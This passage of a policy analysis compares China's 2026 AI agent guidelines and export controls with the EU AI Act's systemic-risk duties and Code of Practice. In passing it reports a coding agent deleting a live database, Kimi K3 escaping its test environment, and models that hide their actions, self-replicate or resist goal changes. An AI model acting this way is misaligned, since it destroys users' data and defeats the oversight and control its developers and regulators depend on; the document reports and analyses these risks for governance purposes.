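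### Emergency plans and Xi Jinping's statements

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes. The entry alone is weak evidence, because network data security is on the same list and officials could have had a large data leak in mind.

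TC260 supplied more detail in a guide to emergency response for generative AI services, which it drafted in December 2024 and issued in September 2025. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and covers AI-generated cyberattacks, backdoors and tampering with models. Under the guide, providers should prepare their staff and systems before an emergency, monitor the model's inputs and outputs automatically in real time, act quickly when something goes wrong, and review their response afterwards.

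A company that follows the guide would be better prepared for a model that escaped its controls, since it would at least have people on call and a record of what the model did. But the guide is voluntary, like the Framework, and Concordia AI found that it mentions frontier risks only briefly. The guide's warning signs come from a running service, so it is less helpful when a model causes damage during internal testing.

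China's leader, Xi Jinping, has become more explicit about loss of control. In April 2025 he called for early warning and emergency response. In January 2026 he raised loss of control at a Politburo study session, when discussing future technologies in general. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, he said publicly that AI should "always remain under human control". DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert commentary published at Stanford University, identifies that speech as his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI.

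It is less clear what he fears. Chinese officials have long used the word "controllable" to mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, as DigiChina points out, and the speech does not show whether they worry about misaligned AI. Some of the concern is about foreign models. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure. This is a concern about catastrophic misuse, but the obvious response is stronger cyber defence, which would not require Chinese developers to do anything before releasing a model.

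In a May 2026 podcast interview, ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a guest said that AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but that the government had not made up its mind about it. This fits the documents fairly well, since Xi has endorsed human control as a goal but has not said publicly what developers must give up to achieve it.

### What developers do without compulsion

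In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards (including for alignment), and fix vulnerabilities promptly. Five more joined in July 2025, when the organisers updated the text to include a promise to assess the abuse of AI in "frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues read this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. The commitments are worded so loosely that an outsider could hardly prove a company had broken them.

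DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can replicate themselves or carry out cyberattacks. It did not publish the evaluations, so outsiders cannot judge how hard the tests were or whether the results affected a release.

The most specific Chinese proposal came from Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute. Their July 2025 Frontier AI Risk Management Framework covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, and sets two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model approaches one should add protection and oversight before continuing. A red line marks unacceptable risk and can lead to limits on further development or release.

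For biology, one red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". A developer would first forecast the model's abilities from scaling laws, which relate performance to the resources used in training. Before deployment, it would run tests such as WMDP-Bio, which covers hazardous biological knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research skills. It would continue to monitor the model in use. These benchmarks can show what a model knows, but a high score does not establish that a novice could complete the laboratory work with the model's help.

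Researchers have since put the scheme into practice. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a technical report from February, describes new experiments on deception, on agents that change as they expand their own memory and tools, and on self-replication with limited resources. It also tests ways to reduce these dangers. Chinese regulators who wanted to require such tests could therefore draw on domestic expertise.

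A company that publishes its own frontier safety policy makes a more specific promise than the signatories of the 2024 commitments did. The three Chinese companies that promised such a policy at the Seoul summit had not published one when Zhang and colleagues surveyed them. The Shanghai framework is a voluntary model for companies to adopt.

The industry shows signs of interest. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie have spoken publicly about safety evaluation, according to Tsinghua CISS, a university centre for security studies. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that ByteDance has a new safety department. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent are among the listed contributors to the World Internet Conference report by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh. The report recommends setting capability thresholds in advance and having the means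 to roll back a model or shut it down, but it explicitly does not represent the position of any contributor's institution.

Two releases in 2026 are better evidence, because the companies gave something up. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model was nearly as good at hacking as leading American ones. Z.ai offered to use a GLM model to scan open-source projects for bugs, which gives defenders a head start. But the company conceded that it could not control how people modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports.

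Moonshot intervened earlier, removing cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering reduced the gain from 57.5 percentage points to 48, or by about a sixth.

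Moonshot accepted a weaker result on a test that customers and rivals can see, and a safeguard in the training data is harder to remove than a refusal to answer. But the model still became much better at hacking than its predecessor, and Moonshot published the weights in November, so anyone with enough data and computing power can try to train the missing skills back in. Both companies also set their own limits and can change them for future models.

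Loss of control has received less of this attention. Concordia AI, which runs a platform that monitors frontier models, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August the British government's AI Security Institute found that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 had bypassed its isolated test environment. Removing hacking material might limit the damage such a model could do, but would not by itself stop it from trying to bypass a test environment.

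### A forerunner of regulation or a piece of diplomacy

The Framework reveals more about future law if it is meant for Chinese ministries and companies, because its passages on catastrophe are then more likely to become standards. If it is meant mainly for foreigners, those passages may serve to present China as a responsible power.

The diplomatic reading has good textual support. In the English text reproduced in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), TC260 states that the framework is meant to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative and promote consensus among governments, companies and others. Sheehan and Singer note that the first two versions each came with an official English translation and that parts of the text call for international cooperation. State media promoted the second version abroad in similar terms. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global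 Collaboration, Risk Management*, presented it as a response to both the opportunities and the risks of AI.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, began in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) conclude that its main function is to represent China in international discussions. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test frontier models itself.

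The association may still affect policy at home. Its leading figures include former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, computer scientist Andrew Yao, and State Council adviser Xue Lan. Singer and colleagues think some of these experts are genuinely worried about catastrophe, but that the government's support probably comes mainly from wanting to take part in global governance. Some member institutions do run tests. In 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology evaluated fifteen code-writing models from Chinese developers and rated two as high risk, partly based on how often non-experts could use them to produce complete attack code.

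In 2025 Geopolitechs predicted that a new China-led world AI organisation would displace CnAISDA as China's main body for safety diplomacy. The 2026 Framework gives this prediction some support by naming the World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for cooperation. Talks with Washington gave Beijing another reason to discuss catastrophic risk. Carnegie Endowment (2026) supported putting AI on the agenda for the Trump-Xi meeting of May 2026, and the two governments opened an AI dialogue that month.

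Sheehan and Singer still think the 2025 version is aimed mainly at a domestic audience. Its predecessor had already led to Chinese standards. The CAC released the new version during a national cybersecurity week, one week before the United Nations General Assembly, which would have offered a much larger foreign audience. At the UN, China instead presented a vague initiative on spreading AI through the economy. The acknowledgments list Chinese laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, whose staff would have to apply any resulting standard.

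This argument is persuasive for the document as a whole but less so for its treatment of catastrophe. The standards that Sheehan and Singer could cite in 2025 dealt with labels, so the Framework could be a working plan for content but mostly diplomacy on weapons and loss of control. But its instructions to filter training data or install circuit breakers have little diplomatic use, and the proposed agent standards would make some of its guidance on human control part of ordinary engineering practice.

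Chinese companies had not yet changed their priorities much by spring 2026. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that people in Chinese industry were still concerned mainly with American chip restrictions, model filing, content compliance, rules on AI companions and copyright in training data.

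## China's 2026 rules on AI agents and on exporting frontier models

In 2026 Chinese ministries began to impose duties that address some of the dangers described in TC260's guidance. The main measures concern AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, and the export of advanced AI technology. The clearest new duty, in force since 16 October, requires companies to register certain AI technologies with the commerce ministry before exporting them. Neither the agent guidelines nor the export rules require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before release.

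### Agents and "operational loss of control"

The CAC and other authorities issued guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, developers must get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities.

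That list suggests a fairly modest meaning, closer to a coding agent deleting a company's live database, as one did in July 2025, than to humans losing authority altogether. To follow the guidelines, a company running such an agent would need an alarm that goes off when a deletion starts, ways to pause the agent and cut off its access, and a backup. The agent would also have to ask the user before deleting anything important.

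The same precautions would help against a more capable agent, up to a point. Although a company can restore a database, it cannot recall a copy of a model that has reached someone else's server. Detection is also harder if the agent hides what it is doing. TC260 warned in September that some models do this.

The guidelines are probably not legally binding. Reuters writes that they "require" these abilities but mentions no penalty. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh list the document as official opinions, a form that Chinese ministries generally use to set policy. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a lawyers' overview, mentions new rules on agents but does not list them among the administrative measures in the current framework.

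The trial measures on ethics review, also from spring 2026, have more force. Legal 500 describes the review as mandatory. Organisations must set up internal ethics committees, which review most AI activities. Outside experts may also have to review systems that can influence human behaviour, models with a large effect on public opinion, and highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings. Requiring review of the last category comes close to a binding duty on loss of control. But that category depends partly on where a company deploys the system, so a frontier model being tested in a laboratory may well fall outside it.

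On 6 November the industry ministry issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with built-in agents, according to 极客网's *第一线DYXnet AI 安全方案* (2026), an article promoting a security vendor. According to a companion piece from 极客网, the notice provides for risk assessment and for testing before a device may connect to the network. Phone makers need network approval to sell in China, so they can hardly ignore such tests. The notice deals with permissions, communications, data security and users' rights, which mostly concern consumer harm. It does not cover models that a company runs on its own network.

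Two days earlier, twenty organisations led by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology had launched a pact on agents. It covers monitoring, control of behaviour and circuit breakers, which are more relevant to loss of control, but it is self-regulation.

### The registration duty and the draft catalogue

The commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48 on 16 October 2026. It contains a draft that has no legal force yet and a registration duty that took effect the same day.

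The draft would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The public could comment until 15 November. The commerce ministry's official text (商务部, 2026) sets no date for the final version. The registration duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

Exporters of the listed technologies must register when they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for use abroad, or pass ownership or control of it to a foreign party. The ministry can add cases by notice. Exporters must also register exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. Before licensing the unpublished weights of a listed model to a company in Singapore, for example, a Chinese laboratory must give the ministry both parties' details, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price.

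The form has no question about whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The announcement also does not make registration depend on approval, so the ministry mainly gains information. The ministry's spokesperson said the purposes were to learn about demand for exports, improve management and guard against potential risks.

The first registrations went through quickly. By 23 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to state television. Publishing new weights therefore seems to count as an export. The CAC's filing rules probably do not cover models released only as open weights. Registration fills a small part of that gap, because the developer of a listed model must now at least notify a ministry before publishing it.

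### Which technologies the draft would restrict

Nanfengchuang's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), a Chinese magazine article, sets out the technical thresholds. The draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capabilities rank in the global top ten.

The tests select different models. Take a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for each token, and suppose its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens. Its training compute is about

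6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

less than a tenth of the compute threshold. If the ministries count all parameters, the draft would restrict it on size alone.

Nanfengchuang puts Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 above 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. However, DeepSeek has already published the model's weights, and the draft excludes technology that is public through open-source release or academic papers. This exclusion does not cover ERNIE 5.0, because it is closed.

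The export rules set separate thresholds for agents. They restrict planning technology that can break a task into at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in dividing up the task and 90% success on the steps. They also restrict technology that can choose among at least 200 outside tools with 90% accuracy and succeed 90% of the time when combining three or more of them, as well as systems that coordinate at least 60 agents at once. These thresholds measure autonomy, which is relevant to loss of control, but a developer would use them to find out whether it needs an export licence.

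China's draft rules would prohibit exports of models trained on "core data", the legal category most sensitive for national security, and of high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). They would also prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. Exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities would be restricted and require a licence.

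The rules for a restricted model depend on how foreigners get access to it. The table is based on the ministry's explanation, as reported by Xinhua, and on Nanfengchuang's account of what the draft restricts.

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers the model abroad through an API, app or website | No export control |
| Installs a light version on a user's device | No export control |
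| Publishes new weights | Automatic licence |
| Installs the model in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs an unpublished model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence needed |
| Sells the technology to a foreign buyer | Licence needed |

The details may change. Lawyers who took part in the discussions told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had kept adjusting some of the AI thresholds as the industry developed, and that companies now wanted clearer operating instructions.

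### Dangerous technology or national asset

Officials might restrict these exports because the technology is dangerous in the wrong hands, or because it is valuable and they want to keep it in China. Only the first motive would make the announcement catastrophic-risk regulation.

The cyber provisions fit the first motive well. The spokesperson warned that non-state actors or malicious groups could use malicious-code technology to attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and so endanger national security and humanity's common security. The stated aims include preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. One proposed biomedical control concerns pathogenic microorganisms, an area where a government has obvious safety reasons to restrict exports.

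Much of the rest fits the second motive better. The catalogue also includes solar cells, which pose no catastrophic risk. The spokesperson also promised to remove technologies once they are no longer advanced, which makes sense if the aim is to protect a commercial lead. A model that could help make a biological weapon does not become safer when other models overtake it, although restricting it achieves less once foreigners can get equivalent help elsewhere. A ministry concerned mainly with danger would still have to assess what the model can do, which cannot be determined from its rank or size.

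The registration duty also covers foreign takeovers, and the Manus case suggests why. Manus, a Chinese-developed agent company, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta announced that December that it would buy the company for $2–2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. Nanfengchuang describes the case as an important push towards the new controls, which it says put technological sovereignty first. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also mention national security and preventing the outflow of core technologies.

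Earlier, in July, the commerce ministry consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign downloads of their model weights while leaving online access open. The aim was to slow acquisitions of advanced technology, according to the press report summarised in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. RANE's *China Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that officials also considered restricting funding for AI start-ups and treating the theft or leak of proprietary model technology as a national security offence.

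Safety may still have influenced the timing. RANE notes that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was by then almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. The US government had also set a precedent in June by requiring Anthropic to get licences before exporting its Mythos and Fable models, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) places the Chinese draft in the context of China's rivalry with the US.

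The treatment of open weights fits neither explanation well. If the aim is to stop dangerous technology from spreading, an automatic licence for publication leaves open the route that is hardest to reverse. The licence presumably does not cover the prohibited technologies, but a general model can be good at hacking without being a malicious-code tool. It is also strange to let companies give their models away if the aim is to guard an asset.

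More likely, Beijing values the customers and influence that open models bring, and objects mainly to private deals that hand technology and engineers to one foreign owner. In August, Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government insists on both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. The October draft leans towards openness for now. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, about three weeks after registration began.

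Although the licence is automatic, officials could later make it harder to get. Catherine Thorbecke reaches roughly this conclusion in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Straits Times opinion piece that argues Beijing is showing it can shut off the flow of open models. If the government came to fear open weights for safety reasons, it would already have a legal tool for restricting them, which it lacked a year earlier.

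On balance, the second motive explains more of the draft. The cyber provisions do control catastrophic misuse, but they do so by keeping technology inside China. They do not change what a developer must do before offering a model to the Chinese public, or apply to a model that escapes its developer's control during internal testing.

### The Cybersecurity Law, a new benchmark and the prospects of an AI law

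Duties on domestic developers would need another legal basis, and Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law supplies a broad one. As translated by Cowhig (2026) in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence*, it says that the state supports research on algorithms, builds up training data and computing power, improves ethical norms, and "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision". The article assigns all of these tasks to the state, but Legal 500 considers it a basis for later AI rules.

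Those rules could concern any kind of harm. Zou Xuegeng, the legal scholar whose commentary Cowhig translated, illustrates AI's risks with face-swapping and voice-cloning fraud. He also cites the Supreme People's Court's September opinions on AI disputes, which clarify how judges should handle both. These are established consumer harms, and his examples suggest that a lawyer can welcome Article 20 without thinking of catastrophe.

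The industry ministry's planned safety benchmark has a similar focus. In July 2026 a research centre under the ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build the benchmark because it considered existing frameworks inadequate. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The centre plans to combine automated stress tests with human oversight, and to look for hallucinations, data leaks and ways around a model's safeguards.

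The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard behind the CAC's filing procedure. The centre is therefore probably building better tests for the same list, which does not include CBRN weapons or loss of control. Better tests of whether users can bypass safeguards would still help against misuse. "Value alignment" could in principle include a model's hidden aims, but in China it could equally mean core socialist values.

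A general AI law could go further. The national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500 reports that no official draft has appeared. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, called for faster progress on the law, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree.

Two academic drafts, neither of which has legal effect, give some idea of the options. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led work on a model law that would create a dedicated AI regulator, set separate obligations for foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses), and require licences for high-risk activities. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law propose stricter governance of advanced systems and fuller rules on liability.

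A licensing system could require proof of safety before release, and a dedicated regulator might care less about content than the CAC does. But Chinese regulators have so far preferred narrow rules for particular technologies, which they can write quickly. The rules on AI companions took effect less than seven months after the public draft of December 2025, while the general AI law has been on the legislature's agenda since 2025 and still has no official draft. Duties on catastrophic risk may therefore arrive sooner through a narrow measure, such as an amendment to the filing standard, than through the general law.

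## How catastrophic risk entered the European Union's AI Act

Since August 2025, EU law has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them and reduce their systemic risks, including the risks of helping people build weapons and of escaping human control. Chinese law still has no such requirement. EU lawmakers added the requirement late to the AI Act, which the European Commission had designed for other purposes.

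### The 2021 proposal

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal borrowed the method of EU product-safety law, under which a manufacturer of toys or lifts makes sure its product meets legal requirements, attaches a CE mark and answers to market inspectors afterwards. Besides safety, the proposal's other main aim was to protect fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination.

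The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few practices, including social scoring by public authorities and most live facial recognition by police in public places. Its "high-risk" category covered many systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a university place or asylum, along with safety components of certain products and of critical infrastructure. Providers of these systems would need risk management, suitable data, records and human oversight. Chatbots and deepfakes would need only a notice to the public. Most other AI faced no new duties.

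Under the Commission's proposal, a system's category depended on its intended purpose. A tool for ranking job applicants would be high-risk, but the language model inside it had no specific purpose and so fell into no category. No one had a duty to find out whether the model could also explain how to culture a pathogen. OpenAI had released GPT-3 ten months before the proposal, so the Commission could have known about such models, but few politicians had used one.

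The proposal did require that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system, for instance with a stop button. This helps an operator halt a faulty machine but is much less useful against a model that disables its own shutdown script.

### ChatGPT and the December 2023 compromise

Member states had begun to discuss general-purpose systems before ChatGPT launched. In December 2022, a week after the launch, they adopted a position they had mostly drafted beforehand. The position would have extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and left the details to later Commission rules. They still worried mainly that such a system might be built into a high-risk product.

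The European Parliament went further in June 2023, after ChatGPT had made the technology familiar. Its version of the Act required developers of all "foundation models" to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. That autumn Spain, which chaired the talks among governments, suggested lighter duties for most models and stricter ones for the most capable.

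France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper in November 2023, arguing that the Act should regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying models to "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing a model's abilities and limits. The three governments feared that model rules would hold back European challengers, above all Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg.

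Their argument has some merit, since the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. But a small company that builds on someone else's model can hardly remove information about pathogens from it, and a criminal who misuses the model directly will not follow rules for applications.

Negotiators agreed on rules for general-purpose models in talks that ended late on 8 December 2023. All providers of these models would have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Only providers of models with systemic risk would have to test for and reduce large-scale dangers. The codes remained as a way to demonstrate compliance, but the duties were now binding and enforceable by fines. The compute threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ FLOP, also made agreement easier, because at the time it probably covered only GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini, and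 no European model.

This history gives some support to the view that a generally cautious regulator eventually addresses the worst dangers, as the EU did within three years of the Act's first draft. But in May 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies publicly compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so lawmakers were also responding to a fear already in the news. France and Germany, which have been wary of other technologies such as genetically modified crops, also resisted rules for AI models when they had promising developers of their own.

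### How a model comes under the systemic-risk rules

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Six of its 113 articles make up the chapter on general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

Article 51 places a model in the stricter group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

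A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that a model will meet it. Suppose a company trains on 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and achieves 40% of that speed. The cluster performs

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second,

and reaches 10²⁵ after 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks. Since a company plans such a run well ahead, it will usually know before training starts that it has to notify.

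The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the systemic-risk group. After a designation, the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

The Commission's power to designate models matters most for those below the threshold, which may include Kimi K2. The Commission can still designate such a model after considering its size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. The number of users therefore matters in the EU, as it does in China, but a powerful model with few users can still qualify.

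Open weights do not exempt a model from these duties. The Act spares free and open-source models much of the ordinary paperwork, unless they pose systemic risk.

The Act defines systemic risk broadly. The risk must stem from the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The effect can arise from a model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Mass discrimination might therefore qualify even if no one dies. The preamble, which guides interpretation but imposes no duties of its own, is more specific. It mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, and difficulty controlling models that depart from human intentions.

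### Four duties and the fines behind them

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to do four things:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those that arise from development;
- record serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models;
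- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

These duties are binding and cover both misuse and loss of control. The maximum fine for a breach is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover therefore risks €300 million. Lawmakers set a higher maximum of 7% for prohibited practices such as social scoring, so a company can be fined more for some violations of individual rights than for failing to test a model for catastrophic capabilities.

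The Act covers internal use less well. Its duties apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, and it generally excludes research, testing and development before that point. A company that intends to sell a model must also consider risks from developing it. But a company that trains a model, however capable, and uses it only for its own research probably has no duties to the Commission.

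### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how to evaluate a model or how much risk is acceptable. Independent experts filled in the details in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025 after a drafting process with about a thousand participants. It has chapters on transparency and copyright, and a safety and security chapter that applies only to models with systemic risk.

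Signatories must always assess four risks:

- **CBRN:** the model makes it significantly easier to carry out a CBRN attack, or makes such an attack more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** the Code mentions deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals as possible sources.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
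- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The fourth is closest to content control, though it concerns what a model can do to people at scale and does not prohibit particular opinions. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to fundamental rights.

Within four weeks of notifying the Commission about its model, a company that follows the Code first writes a Safety and Security Framework, the EU's version of a frontier safety policy. The framework divides each risk into tiers, defined mainly by measurable capabilities. A CBRN tier might begin where the model gives a novice substantial help in growing a dangerous pathogen. Zhang and colleagues note that at least one tier must describe capabilities that none of the company's current models has reached, and that the company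 must estimate when it will develop a model that passes the highest tier it has already reached.

During development, the company runs lighter tests at "trigger points", which it can set by training compute, stage of development or level of user access. Before launch, it carries out a full assessment in which it gathers evidence about each risk, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. It then compares the result with its risk tiers, leaving a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards, restrict access or withhold the model.

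The company sends the Commission a report on the model, normally by the launch date, but does not have to wait for approval. The Commission can read the full framework and the report, while the public may get only summaries.

After release, the company must report serious incidents involving the model by deadlines that depend on the harm:

| Harm to which the model contributed | Deadline for first report |
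|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That removes one reason to stay silent, much as a blameless postmortem does inside a company.

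Parts of the Code are meant to shape companies' safety culture directly. Companies must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. They must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turns the first requirement into a checklist and relates all of them to practice in other safety-critical industries. A regulator can check an organisation chart fairly easily, but will find it harder to tell whether a company listens to an engineer who wants to delay a launch.

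Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It had criticised the rest as harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions as overreach. Meta refused to sign any of it, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no Chinese companies.

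xAI's choice suggests that catastrophic-risk rules were not the most contentious part, at least for that company. Meta remains bound by Article 55 despite refusing, and signing does not guarantee that a company complies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity, although providers may rely on them to demonstrate compliance. It also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU.

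### The rest of the Act and the 2026 postponement

Most of the Act is still about uses of AI and the rights of people affected by them. Since February 2025 it has banned practices such as harmful manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people and social scoring. Its longest chapter covers high-risk systems.

Transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies must tell chatbot users that they are dealing with AI, label deepfakes, and mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on these rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

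These labels resemble China's but have more exceptions. Developers don't have to tell users that they are talking to AI when this is obvious, and the rules for deepfakes are lighter in evidently satirical or artistic works. Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher quoted by Soares, points out that AI can persuade people even after they learn they are talking to a chatbot.

In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties as part of a wider effort to simplify its laws. Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The amendments came into force on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties had been due to apply.

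| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged for existing bans; 2 December 2026 for two new ones |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but older systems had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
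| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amending regulation did not change the dates for the systemic-risk duties. Article 113(b) of the Act started the chapter on general-purpose models, apart from the fines, on 2 August 2025. The regulation replaces points (a) and (c) of that article and adds a point (d), but leaves (b) unchanged. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also finds that the regulation does not suspend or defer the model duties.

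The amendments also kept an older grace period for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. Their providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, is one of these models. This gap in coverage shrinks as newer models replace old ones, although people can keep using published weights indefinitely.

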